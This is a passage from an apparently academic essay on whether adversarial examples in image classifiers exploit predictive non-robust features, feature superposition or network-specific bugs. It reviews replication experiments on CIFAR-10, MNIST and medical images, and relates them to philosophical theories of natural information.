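Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations are not needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, until it classified 63.1 per cent of test images correctly. He then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images scored 49.7 per cent on the test set, although all its training labels were wrong.

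He got a similar result with images from a different task. He took Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and used a network that could read handwritten digits to label each picture with a digit, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures then read 91 per cent of real handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace regards all of this as distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. The wrong labels come from the original network's outputs, so they carry information about how it classifies images. On this reading, the new network in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues learns about the original network, and learns about cats and dogs only through it.

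Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this description but say it is compatible with their own. They argue that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiments also work when its architecture differs from the original's. It must be copying features, and these will help with new photographs only if they were already good features. The researchers also doubt that a network's answers are generally enough to reconstruct it. A few points can determine a linear classifier, but others have failed to recover a large network from its answers to random inputs. The labels in Nakkiran's special dataset also matched the original network's answers, but a new network trained on them did not recover the original's behaviour.

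One of Wallace's examples helps show what distillation leaves unexplained. He gave 32 points on a plane random labels, trained a small network to memorise them, and perturbed each point until the network labelled it differently. A new network trained on the perturbed points and their wrong labels recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. Nothing about a point's position predicted its label, so the new network must have recovered what the first had memorised. But Wallace tested it on the same 32 points, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that neither network had trained on, where memorised labels would not help.

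Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment also differs from the shifted-label one in how the images get their labels. His network labelled each image according to what the image resembled. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that it might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and that a new network could learn from this to associate frogs with green, a feature people can see. In the shifted-label dataset, the rule fixes the label before anyone perturbs the image, regardless of what it looks like, so anything in the image that teaches the correct use of the label has to come from the perturbation.

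Wallace is therefore right that learning from wrong labels does not by itself demonstrate non-robust features, but his results do not account for the 43.7 per cent figure.

### Superficial correlations

In a comment that Engstrom and colleagues also answer, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer object less to the findings than to the importance attached to them. Researchers who study distribution shift, the difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on, had long held that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, which predict the label well in one collection of images but may not in another. Hendrycks and Gilmer regard non-robust features as a special case of these correlations.

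They point to networks trained on photographs filtered so that only the finest detail remains. The filtered pictures, which no attacker had altered, look plain grey to people, yet the networks classified half of ImageNet's test images correctly. They also argue that adversarial training only replaces some superficial correlations with others. In one comparison, it lowered a network's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

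Engstrom and colleagues welcome the filtered-image result as further evidence that networks use features people find meaningless. They agree that researchers should study more kinds of change than small perturbations. But they say that most researchers had explained sensitivity to noise by flaws that better models would not have, rather than by useful features.

If Hendrycks and Gilmer are right, the claim that perturbations change predictive features is easier to believe but supports fewer conclusions. A superficial correlation is predictive by definition, and it is also the standard example of something a good classifier should not rely on.

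### Later replications

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the experiments with several datasets and kinds of perturbation. They excluded the correct class from the random draw, so every label was wrong. With perturbations limited in overall length, new networks scored 77.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training on random labels and 42.8 per cent after training on shifted ones. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 92.9 and 38.4 per cent, and for Fashion-MNIST they were 54.8 and 25.1 per cent.

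The shifted-label result depends heavily on the details of the experiment. When Kumano and colleagues limited the change to each intensity, the new network's accuracy rose to 51.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 but fell to 10.3 per cent, about chance, on MNIST. When they allowed changes to only a few pixels, accuracy was 16.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 per cent on MNIST, where the network had evidently learned from the visible digits. Nakkiran's networks also relied more on visible features than those of Ilyas and colleagues did. With a limit on the overall length of the perturbation, his network gave the correct label 33.2 per cent of the time and the shifted one 27.3 per cent. With a limit on each intensity, it gave the correct label 23.7 per cent of the time and the shifted one 40.4 per cent. Even so, 23.7 per cent is far more than visible features alone would produce. Networks can evidently learn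 from the perturbations in many settings, but they do not always rely on them more than on visible features.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of pictures, which rules out the possibility that, say, a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" has a real horse in the background. Networks trained on the perturbed noise correctly classified about 28 per cent of real MNIST digits and 30 per cent of Fashion-MNIST pictures, but only 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for what a network learns from noise to work on them.

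Mouton and colleagues applied the method to medical images. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) replaced adversarial perturbations with alterations that change a network's answer but keep the image close to real data, and found that new networks learned from these about as well.

### Why a perturbation can teach a network

Kumano and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Consider a small network with a single hidden layer that must tell cats (*y* = +1) from dogs (*y* = −1). Treat each training image *x* as a list of numbers, and suppose that the images are nearly at right angles to each other, as lists of very many numbers often are. After long training, such a network makes the same decisions as a weighted sum of the intensities, whose weights are

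*w* = Σ λₖ *yₖ* *xₖ*, with every λₖ greater than zero.

The weights are a combination of all the training images, with the cats added and the dogs subtracted. The perturbation that most raises the score for a target *t* is a step of length ε in the direction *t* · *w*. This perturbation looks like noise, but it is also a combination of the cat and dog images.

Now train a new network on the perturbed images with their targets as labels. It too will decide by a blend of its training images. If all *N* images count equally, its score for a new photograph *z* is

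(1/*N*) Σ *tₙ*⟨*xₙ*, *z*⟩ + ε⟨*w*, *z*⟩/‖*w*‖,

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The first term comes from the visible pictures and their assigned labels. The second comes from the perturbations, and it always has the same sign as the original network's score for *z*. Each perturbation contains a factor of *tₙ* and its label supplies another, and *tₙ* × *tₙ* is 1 whether the target is "cat" or "dog". All the perturbations therefore push in the same direction.

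With random targets, the contributions to the first term tend to cancel, so the second term dominates except for photographs that closely resemble a few particular training images. With two classes swapped, the contributions don't cancel, because the visible content of every image pushes the network towards the wrong answer. To explain why a new network may still succeed, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary networks rely mainly on non-robust features. Their proof therefore helps more with the random-label result than with the shifted-label result, which is the one that needs explaining. The proof also requires perturbations much smaller than those in the experiments.

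*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the requirement about right angles and proves a theorem that holds for any collection of data. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the new network will agree with the original on any input that meets three conditions. Roughly, two simplified formulas that approximate the networks must agree about the input, and neither may be close to undecided.

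That generality limits what the theorem can show about cats. It guarantees agreement with the original network, not with the truth, so it would hold even if someone had labelled that network's training images by tossing a coin. This is close to Wallace's view of the experiments. The evidence that the copied features predict anything comes from the new networks' accuracy on real test photographs.

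Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the effect of a perturbation differently. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units. They call this superposition. The patterns overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This rarely matters in ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their overlaps with "cat" add up. The perturbation would then consist largely of traces of features unrelated to cats.

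In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that networks with more superposition were also more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They found indirect signs of this effect of adversarial training in a real image classifier. They did not test their account by training on mislabelled images, but they suggest that such training works because attacks combine traces of "genuinely useful circuits". Their account needs some such traces, because if the perturbations contained only features unrelated to cats, a new network would learn to connect those features with "cat", which would not help it recognise ordinary cats unless different networks happened to develop the same overlaps.

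### From whole datasets to a single photograph

The shifted-label experiment is good evidence that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 produce perturbations with patterns that predict the correct labels of new CIFAR-10 photographs. But the perturbation in the running case, which turned one dog into a "cat", may not contain such a pattern. The new network learned from 50,000 perturbed images together, and it could have done so even if only some of them contained predictive patterns, or if each perturbation mixed such a pattern with changes that mean nothing outside the original network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit features of the data from those that do not. It adds that even examples that exploit these features may not teach a new network everything, because they may use only a few of the available features.

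The experiments also provide little evidence about photographs from elsewhere. A pattern could predict "cat" throughout CIFAR-10 because of something about cats, or because of how the people who built the collection found, cropped and shrank their pictures. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later designed as a close imitation of CIFAR-10. The network trained on random labels got 55 per cent right and the one trained on shifted labels 44 per cent, so their success was not limited to the original test images. But any pattern that depends on how the original photographs were collected and processed could well appear in both sets.

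## Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

Some adversarial examples change a network's answer without using any feature that predicts the new label in ordinary images. The first step of the four-step argument is false for these bug-type examples. Researchers can produce them on purpose, and standard attacks also produce them when the limit on the size of the change is small.

The definition of a feature that Ilyas and colleagues use seems to rule out adversarial examples that use no predictive feature. Under it, any function of the image is a feature, including the score that an accurate network gives to "cat". That score predicts the label of ordinary photographs, and an attack that makes the network classify dogs as "cat" reverses this relationship. Fooling an accurate network therefore always means changing a useful feature, as the definition has it. Nakkiran calls the definition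 "vacuous" for a similar reason, which is that every population of images would have non-robust features. The claim that an attack changes a useful feature is informative only if the feature is a pattern in the images that a different network could also learn, and researchers test for this using other networks.

### Fooling one network and no other

An ordinary attack moves the image in whatever direction raises the target's score fastest. Nakkiran points out that this direction may include real signs of the target. Perturbing a dog towards "aeroplane", for example, may make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such signs, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. For a dog and the target "cat", his method searches for the altered image *x′* that minimises

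L(*g*, *x′*, "cat") + the average of L(*gᵢ*, *x′*, "dog").

Here *g* is the attacked network, the *gᵢ* are the ten others, and L is a network's error on the image, measured against the stated label. The sum is small when the attacked network classifies the image as a cat and the others still classify it as a dog. A pattern that all eleven networks associate with cats would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search tends to avoid it.

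When each intensity could change by at most 8/255, the attacked network gave the target label 98.6 per cent of the time. A second network that was not used in the search gave it only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then built a shifted-label dataset from the new perturbations. A network trained on it labelled 2.5 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly and gave 75.9 per cent of them the shifted label. It had learned from the visible animals and learned nothing from the perturbations that helped it classify real photographs.

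The second term may also have strengthened patterns that predict "dog", since these help keep the ten other networks answering "dog". The perturbation would then alter a predictive feature, but this change should make "cat" less likely, so it could not explain why the attacked network answered "cat".

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also describes a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is a square that is almost uniformly white (+1) or black (−1). Every pixel varies at random by up to 0.1, and 10 per cent of the squares have the wrong label. Only overall brightness predicts the label, and it is very robust. A classifier that adds up the pixels and checks the sign still identifies the colour after an attacker has shifted every pixel by almost 0.9.

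Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9 per cent of their labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 per pixel, about a ninetieth of what the simple classifier tolerates, could then change the network's answer on almost every new square. To reproduce the wrong labels, the network had to separate a white square labelled "black" from nearly identical white squares labelled "white", using only the random variation in the pixels. Its score therefore had to change steeply over tiny distances, which an attacker can exploit on new squares too. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the images, the network was robust.

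### What the original claim was

Ilyas and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2019 paper that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features", and many readers took this to cover all adversarial examples. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. They accept that a network may rely heavily on pixel patterns unrelated to the labels of new images, and that overfitting can cause this, as in the squares task. They claim only that standard attacks also reverse patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images. This is enough to support their practical conclusion that removing a network's bugs would still leave it vulnerable.

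It is not enough for the four-step argument, because the first step must be true of the particular photograph whose label the argument is meant to explain. If someone shows us a photograph of a dog that a network labels "cat", we need a way to tell which kind of adversarial example the photograph is.

### Sorting adversarial examples

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a score based on four more copies of the attacked network, each trained from different random starting weights. The method averages the probabilities these copies assign to each label, measures how much that average changes between the original photograph and the altered one, and divides the change by the typical distance between the averages for an ordinary dog and an ordinary cat. A score near 1 means that altering the dog photograph changes the average about as much as replacing it with a photograph of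 a cat. A score near 0 means that the average barely changes, so the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that scored below 0.10. Dashes mark limits for which the paper gives no figure.

| Size limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
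| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, bug-type examples are common at the smallest limit and almost absent at 8/255. The attack takes a hundred steps and keeps raising the target's score after the answer has changed, so at larger limits it ends up altering patterns that the other networks also respond to. The decline therefore does not mean that the bugs disappear. Bug-type shares are high for the adversarially trained network, but far fewer attacks on it succeeded. At 5/255 it still labelled 78.8 per cent of images correctly, compared with 0.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

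The dividing line between the two kinds is partly arbitrary. At 1/255, only 23.1 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.01, and according to the paper the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Even so, two further results suggest that the difference is real.

In one test, the researchers applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples as they had to the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Of those made by Nakkiran's method, 3.9 per cent kept it and 85.7 per cent returned to the original photograph's label. If a slight rotation changes the label of an altered dog photograph from "cat" back to "dog", the perturbation probably contained no pattern that the network had learned to associate with cats in general.

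The other result comes from sharpness-aware training, which adjusts a network's weights so that the error stays low even if the weights shift slightly. It considerably reduced the share of bug-type examples, as the table shows, but did not change how large a perturbation had to be to alter patterns that the other networks also use. On average, altering those patterns took a change of about 3/255 per intensity with or without sharpness-aware training, and about 13/255 after adversarial training. Since sharpness-aware training reduced only one of the two weaknesses, this is good evidence that they are separate.

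The score still relies on the assumption that networks agree only about patterns in the data. If the attacked network alone had learned a real sign of cats, a perturbation that used the sign would count as a bug. And if all five networks shared a quirk, a perturbation that exploited it would count as feature-based. Work on superposition suggests how networks might come to share a quirk.

### How features interfere

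Superposition, as described earlier, means that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. A small case shows how an attacker can use the overlap. Suppose a network has two units and must keep track of three kinds of evidence, for "dog", "cat" and "frog". It assigns each a direction, written as a pair of activities:

- dog: (1, 0)
- cat: (0, 1)
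- frog: (−0.6, 0.8)

The dog and cat directions are at right angles, so evidence for one does not affect the score for the other. In two dimensions, no third direction can be at right angles to both. The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, which for cat and frog is 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. For dog and frog it is −0.6. Each unit of frog evidence therefore raises the score for "cat" by 0.8 and lowers the score for "dog" by 0.6. Researchers call these side effects interference.

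Suppose an image has dog evidence of 1.0, cat evidence of 0.8 and no frog evidence. The correct label is the animal with the most evidence. The units have activities (1, 0.8), and the network correctly answers "dog". An attacker then adds 0.2 of frog evidence and nothing else. The activities change to (1 − 0.12, 0.8 + 0.16) = (0.88, 0.96).

| | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
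|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The network now outputs "cat", although the evidence for cats is the same as before and the correct label is still "dog". With three units, the directions could all be at right angles, and the attacker could get that output only by making the cat evidence exceed the dog evidence, which would also make "cat" the correct label.

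Real networks have many more features, with smaller overlaps. Gorton and Lewis explain that a network can suppress small amounts of interference by ignoring activity below a threshold. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of sixty other features, and the network ignores anything below 0.3. An ordinary image that contains two of these features at full strength produces interference of 0.2, which has no effect. An attacker who raises all sixty by 0.1 produces interference of 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6, which is above the threshold.

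### Testing the effect of interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked adversarial examples to superposition. It found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed. It left open how many adversarial examples in practice have this cause.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with the same form as the worked case. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer units than there were classes. The researchers could recalculate the correct label after an attack, which nobody can do for photographs, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct label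 did not. Attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that a standard attack found were close to those predicted from the overlaps. The cosine similarity between them was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0.

When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. They also tested whether small networks are simply fragile. With two units, accuracy under attack was 98.7 per cent for two classes, 31.0 per cent for six and 11.1 per cent for eight. The number of classes alone cannot explain this drop, because a network with five classes and five units scored 92.0 per cent. In another control, they kept one class's direction at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's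 inputs.

The results for photographs are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two units and only 0.16 when it had ten. Yet the networks were about equally easy to fool. Under attacks of up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5 per cent with two units and 13.8 per cent with ten. The researchers take this as evidence that limited capacity is not the cause, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did depend on the width of the layer. But removing most of the interference from the last layer also did little to protect the networks. Either interference in earlier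 layers was enough for the attacks to succeed, or they worked in another way, such as through predictive features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis examined an ImageNet classifier with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, while images altered by a strong attack activated 351. An attack that exploits many small overlaps between features should activate more of them, but the tool may also be less reliable on altered images.

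*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against a simple link between the number of features a network holds and its vulnerability to adversarial examples. If networks are vulnerable because they hold too many features, adversarial training should reduce the number. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number with sparse autoencoders and found that adversarial training reduced it by up to 60 per cent in ten-class tasks but increased it by up to 100 per cent in two-class tasks. In a CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training cut the number by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deepest.

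This counts against the idea that the amount of superposition determines vulnerability, but less so against the idea that attackers exploit interference, because the effect of interference also depends on how the features are arranged. If the frog direction in the worked case were (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with dog and cat. Three features would still share two units, but adding frog evidence would no longer affect the choice between "dog" and "cat".

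### Evidence for "cat" or evidence for something else

In the worked case, the attacker added a pattern that does tend to accompany frogs. The pattern is not evidence of a cat, and it raised the "cat" score only because of where the network happened to store it. The first step of the argument therefore fails here, even though the perturbation consists entirely of meaningful evidence of a frog.

A standard attack would also change the evidence for cats and dogs. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the shortest successful perturbation in a network like this changes each kind of evidence in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the cat and dog directions. In the worked case, the changes are in the ratio −1 for dog, +1 for cat and +1.4 for frog. To close the gap of 0.2 between the cat and dog scores, the attacker lowers the dog evidence by 0.05, raises the cat evidence by 0.05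 and raises the frog evidence by 0.07. About half of the effect comes from real evidence about cats and dogs, and the other half from interference. Without the interference, the answer would have stayed "dog", because the dog evidence is still greater than the cat evidence, at 0.95 against 0.85.

The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as a complement to the feature-based one. Such mixed perturbations would contain some patterns that predict the target, as the shifted-label results require. The only dispute is how much of the change from "dog" to "cat" each account explains, and none of these experiments measures that for photographs. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause.

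Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the accounts. He gave small networks 100 features to store in 20 units. Thirty features were strong, and 70 were weak and stood in for non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition. This result was perhaps easy to get, because a weak feature at full strength could add only 1/900 as much to the error as a strong one. The networks also had to reproduce their input rather than label it, so no feature predicted anything.

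Interference also makes it harder to sort adversarial examples by whether they fool other networks. In the artificial task, when evidence for certain classes regularly occurred together, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way. A perturbation made for one network then fooled another 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the evidence for each class occurred independently. None of these attacks changed the correct label. A perturbation that fools only one network is therefore probably a bug, but interference may still explain much of the effect of one that fools many.

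However, shared interference may not be accidental. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue against treating interference only as noise for a network to minimise. They studied networks that store which words occur in passages of internet text, where many words tend to occur together, and found that related features formed clusters. Similarly, if cats often lie on carpets, an image network might store "carpet" close to "cat", so that signs of a carpet raise the score for "cat". An attacker who added faint traces of carpet to the photograph of the dog would then be exploiting both interference and a pattern that predicts "cat" in ordinary photographs.

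## Whether a predictive feature carries information about the world

Suppose the perturbation on the photograph of the dog contains a pattern that correlates with the label "cat" in ordinary photographs. According to the second step of the argument, a network whose answer varies with this pattern is picking up information about cats. Whether this is true depends on what counts as information and on whether the claim is about the pattern in general or its occurrence in this one photograph.

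### Information as certainty

Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods, even if nobody ever reads them. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains this by a regular dependence of the tracks on the animals that passed. By his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* just when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, although P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

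Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if its reading makes this certain.

Dretske requires certainty for several reasons. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones does not know, before looking, that the ball is red, so it seems wrong to say they have the information that it is. Certainty also allows information to pass along a chain. If a photocopy carries the information in a letter, and a second photocopy carries the information in the first, the second should carry the information in the letter. With a threshold of 90 per cent, each link could meet the threshold while the whole chain did not, because two links at 91 per cent can leave a probability below 90 per cent.

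By this standard, a pattern that occurs in most cats and a few dogs does not carry the information that a photograph shows a cat. The altered photograph of the dog could not carry that information in any case, because the standard requires certainty, and it cannot be certain that a photograph of a dog shows a cat. Dretske remarks that false information is not a kind of information, any more than "a decoy duck is a kind of duck".

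Dretske holds that we always calculate information against background conditions that we treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. This is his reply to the objection that nothing is ever certain, since a gauge can break or a prankster can tamper with it. An attacker who perturbs photographs is much like the prankster. If we treat the absence of attackers as a channel condition, a perfectly reliable sign of cats would carry information about cats in ordinary use. This does not help with the altered dog, because there an attacker is present. Dretske also allows that which conditions we may treat as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter, and an engineer whose classifier has to work among attackers can hardly treat their absence as fixed.

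### Information as a change in probability

Many philosophers think Dretske asks too much. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, already objected to the required probability of 1 in a commentary on his work. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, points out that children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so that even a doorbell would not carry the information that there is a visitor. He proposes that a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data:

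P(state | signal, data) ≠ P(state | data).

Information in this sense is correlational. In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann compares several theories of this type and warns that "correlation" can mean either how often two things occur together or whether one makes the other more probable. A pattern that occurs in 90 per cent of cat photographs doesn't help us tell cats from dogs if it also occurs in 90 per cent of dog photographs. Animals are sensitive to this difference. Stegmann describes experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which rats readily learned to expect a shock after a tone when shocks followed 20 per cent of tones and never came otherwise. The rats hardly learned the connection when shocks were equally likely with and without the tone.

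A useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, always carries correlational information about the label in the population where it is useful, because two quantities that correlate cannot be statistically independent. If "information" means no more than this, the second step of the argument follows almost automatically for any pattern that satisfies the first. But such information is common. If cats often lie on carpets, for example, faint traces of carpet carry information about cats.

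A pattern can also predict a photograph's label without predicting the animal in it, even when the label itself predicts the animal. Suppose that five of every 100 photographs labelled "cat" really show dogs, and that some pattern occurs only in those five. Every photograph with the pattern is then labelled "cat", and most photographs labelled "cat" show cats, but none with the pattern do. If a pattern instead occurs in 90 of the 100, at least 85 of those 90 must show cats. When labels are mostly right, a strong predictor of the label also predicts the animal, but a weak one might only predict the labellers' mistakes.

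### A pattern in cats and dogs

In a set of 100 cat photographs and 100 dog photographs, a pattern that people cannot see might occur in 90 of the cat photographs and ten of the dog photographs. Of the 100 photographs with the pattern, 90 would show cats, so finding the pattern in a photograph would raise the probability that it shows a cat from 50 to 90 per cent.

Now suppose an attacker picks half the dogs at random and alters their photographs so that all 50 have the pattern. Five of the other dogs already had it, so the pattern now occurs in 90 cats and 55 dogs, and the probability of a cat given the pattern falls to 90/145, or 62 per cent. If the attacker also removes the pattern from every cat, no photograph with the pattern shows a cat. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" when the pattern is present and "dog" when it is absent.

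| Photographs | Cats with pattern | Dogs with pattern | Probability of a cat, given the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Half the dogs altered | 90 | 55 | 62% | 67.5% |
| Half the dogs and every cat altered | 0 | 55 | 0% | 22.5% |
| Every dog and every cat altered | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row the classifier is always wrong, but the pattern still carries information. It now indicates a dog with certainty, which meets even Dretske's strict standard, and anyone who knew about the attack could get every answer right by reversing the classifier's answers. The same pattern can be evidence for "cat" in one collection of photographs and against it in another, so asking what information it carries makes sense only for a specified collection.

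Scarantino distinguishes incremental support, which is how much a signal raises a probability, from overall support, which is how high the probability ends up. Scarantino's measure of incremental support is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For the unaltered photographs this is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If there were 9,900 dogs for every 100 cats, and the pattern were as common within each group as before, it would occur in 90 cats and 990 dogs. It would then raise the probability of a cat from 1 to 8.3 per cent. Incremental support would be much higher, at 3.1 bits, but the best answer would still be "dog".

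The running example is similar. Suppose the animal's visible shape leaves only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the photograph shows a cat. If the pattern is nine times as common in cats as in dogs, and is otherwise independent of what people can see, it raises the chance to about 9 in 1,000. A network that answers "cat" because of the pattern has responded to real evidence but ignored much stronger evidence against that answer.

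### Decoys

A hunter's decoy attracts ducks because things on the water with that shape are usually ducks. The shape is informative in general, even though it misleads here. The altered photograph misleads in the same way, because the attacker has added a pattern found mostly in pictures of cats to a picture that has no cat in it.

Philosophers disagree about what correlational information a misleading instance of a signal carries, such as the cat pattern in the altered photograph. Stegmann compares three answers. For Nicholas Shea, information belongs primarily to kinds of signal, and instances seem to inherit it from their kind. The altered photograph would then carry the false information that it shows a cat, which conflicts with the widely held view that natural signs cannot carry falsehoods. For Ruth Millikan, only instances that came about in the usual way carry the information, so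 the pattern in the altered photograph carries none, because it came from an attacker. Stegmann objects that carrying information is then no longer simply a matter of correlation. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that a signal carries at most the information that something is more probable. This can be true even when the thing is absent, so a misleading instance still carries true information.

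The third answer works well for the ten unaltered dogs that happen to have the pattern. They are among the 100 photographs from which we calculated the 90 per cent, and they are why the figure is not 100. The altered dog is not one of those 100. If we know only that a photograph has the pattern and comes from an ordinary collection, the probability of a cat is 90 per cent. If we also know that someone has perturbed it towards "cat", and would have done so whatever it showed, the pattern was bound to be there, so the probability is only 50 per cent. Scarantino's reference to background data allows for both figures, but the network's training gave it no data about attackers.

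The altered photograph does not carry true information that it shows a cat on any of these views, so the second step of the argument is best read as a claim about the pattern in general. Read that way, it can still help explain what the network did. Stegmann shows that a past correlation explains an animal's response indirectly, by explaining how the animal came to respond to such signals. Similarly, the correlation in the training photographs explains why the network's weights raise the score for "cat" when the pattern is present, and the attacker's addition explains why the pattern is present now. Neither explanation requires the pattern to be informative about this dog. They also do not settle whether some state inside the network *misrepresents* the dog as a cat, because that requires a theory of what the state represents and not only of what it correlates with.

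### Familiar images and damaged ones

A correlation can hold in one place and fail in another. Footprints of a certain shape may be an excellent sign of quail in one forest but a poor one in a forest where pheasants leave prints that look the same. Stegmann uses this example to separate the strength of a correlation from the range of circumstances in which it holds. Millikan and Shea require an underlying reason for the correlation, such as a causal connection, while Scarantino and Piccinini do not. Millikan and Shea's argument is that without such a reason, we have no grounds to expect the correlation to continue. Stegmann observes that an animal can learn to rely on a coincidence just as it can on a law. The same is true of a network, and a high score on test images from the same source as its training images does not show which kind of correlation it has learned.

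Mouton and colleagues tested original and damaged medical images from five public collections, which included X-rays, ultrasound images and microscope images of tissue. To isolate non-robust features, they built a random-label dataset from each collection, changing no pixel intensity by more than 4/255. They trained new networks on each dataset, and these networks then classified the unaltered test images.

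The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a network cannot raise its score by always choosing the most common class. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the new network scored 59.2 per cent, where guessing would give 11 per cent. On PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-rays, it scored 81.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The networks also scored well above chance on the other three collections, and the pattern was the same when the researchers doubled the size limit. They conclude that the new networks must have relied on non-robust features alone. This conclusion is too strong, because information from robust features can leak through random relabelling. Shifted labels would have ruled this out.

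In a second comparison, which does not depend on relabelled images, Mouton and colleagues trained some networks normally and others adversarially. They tested both on clean images and on images with damage such as blur, noise and altered contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, damaged | OctMNIST, clean | OctMNIST, damaged |
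|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five collections, ordinary training was 2 to 12 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images. On damaged images it was 8 to 33 points less accurate in all the collections except the pneumonia X-rays. Mouton and colleagues attribute both differences to non-robust features, which raise accuracy on familiar images and lower it on unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but adversarial training is also a harder task and might reduce accuracy for other reasons.

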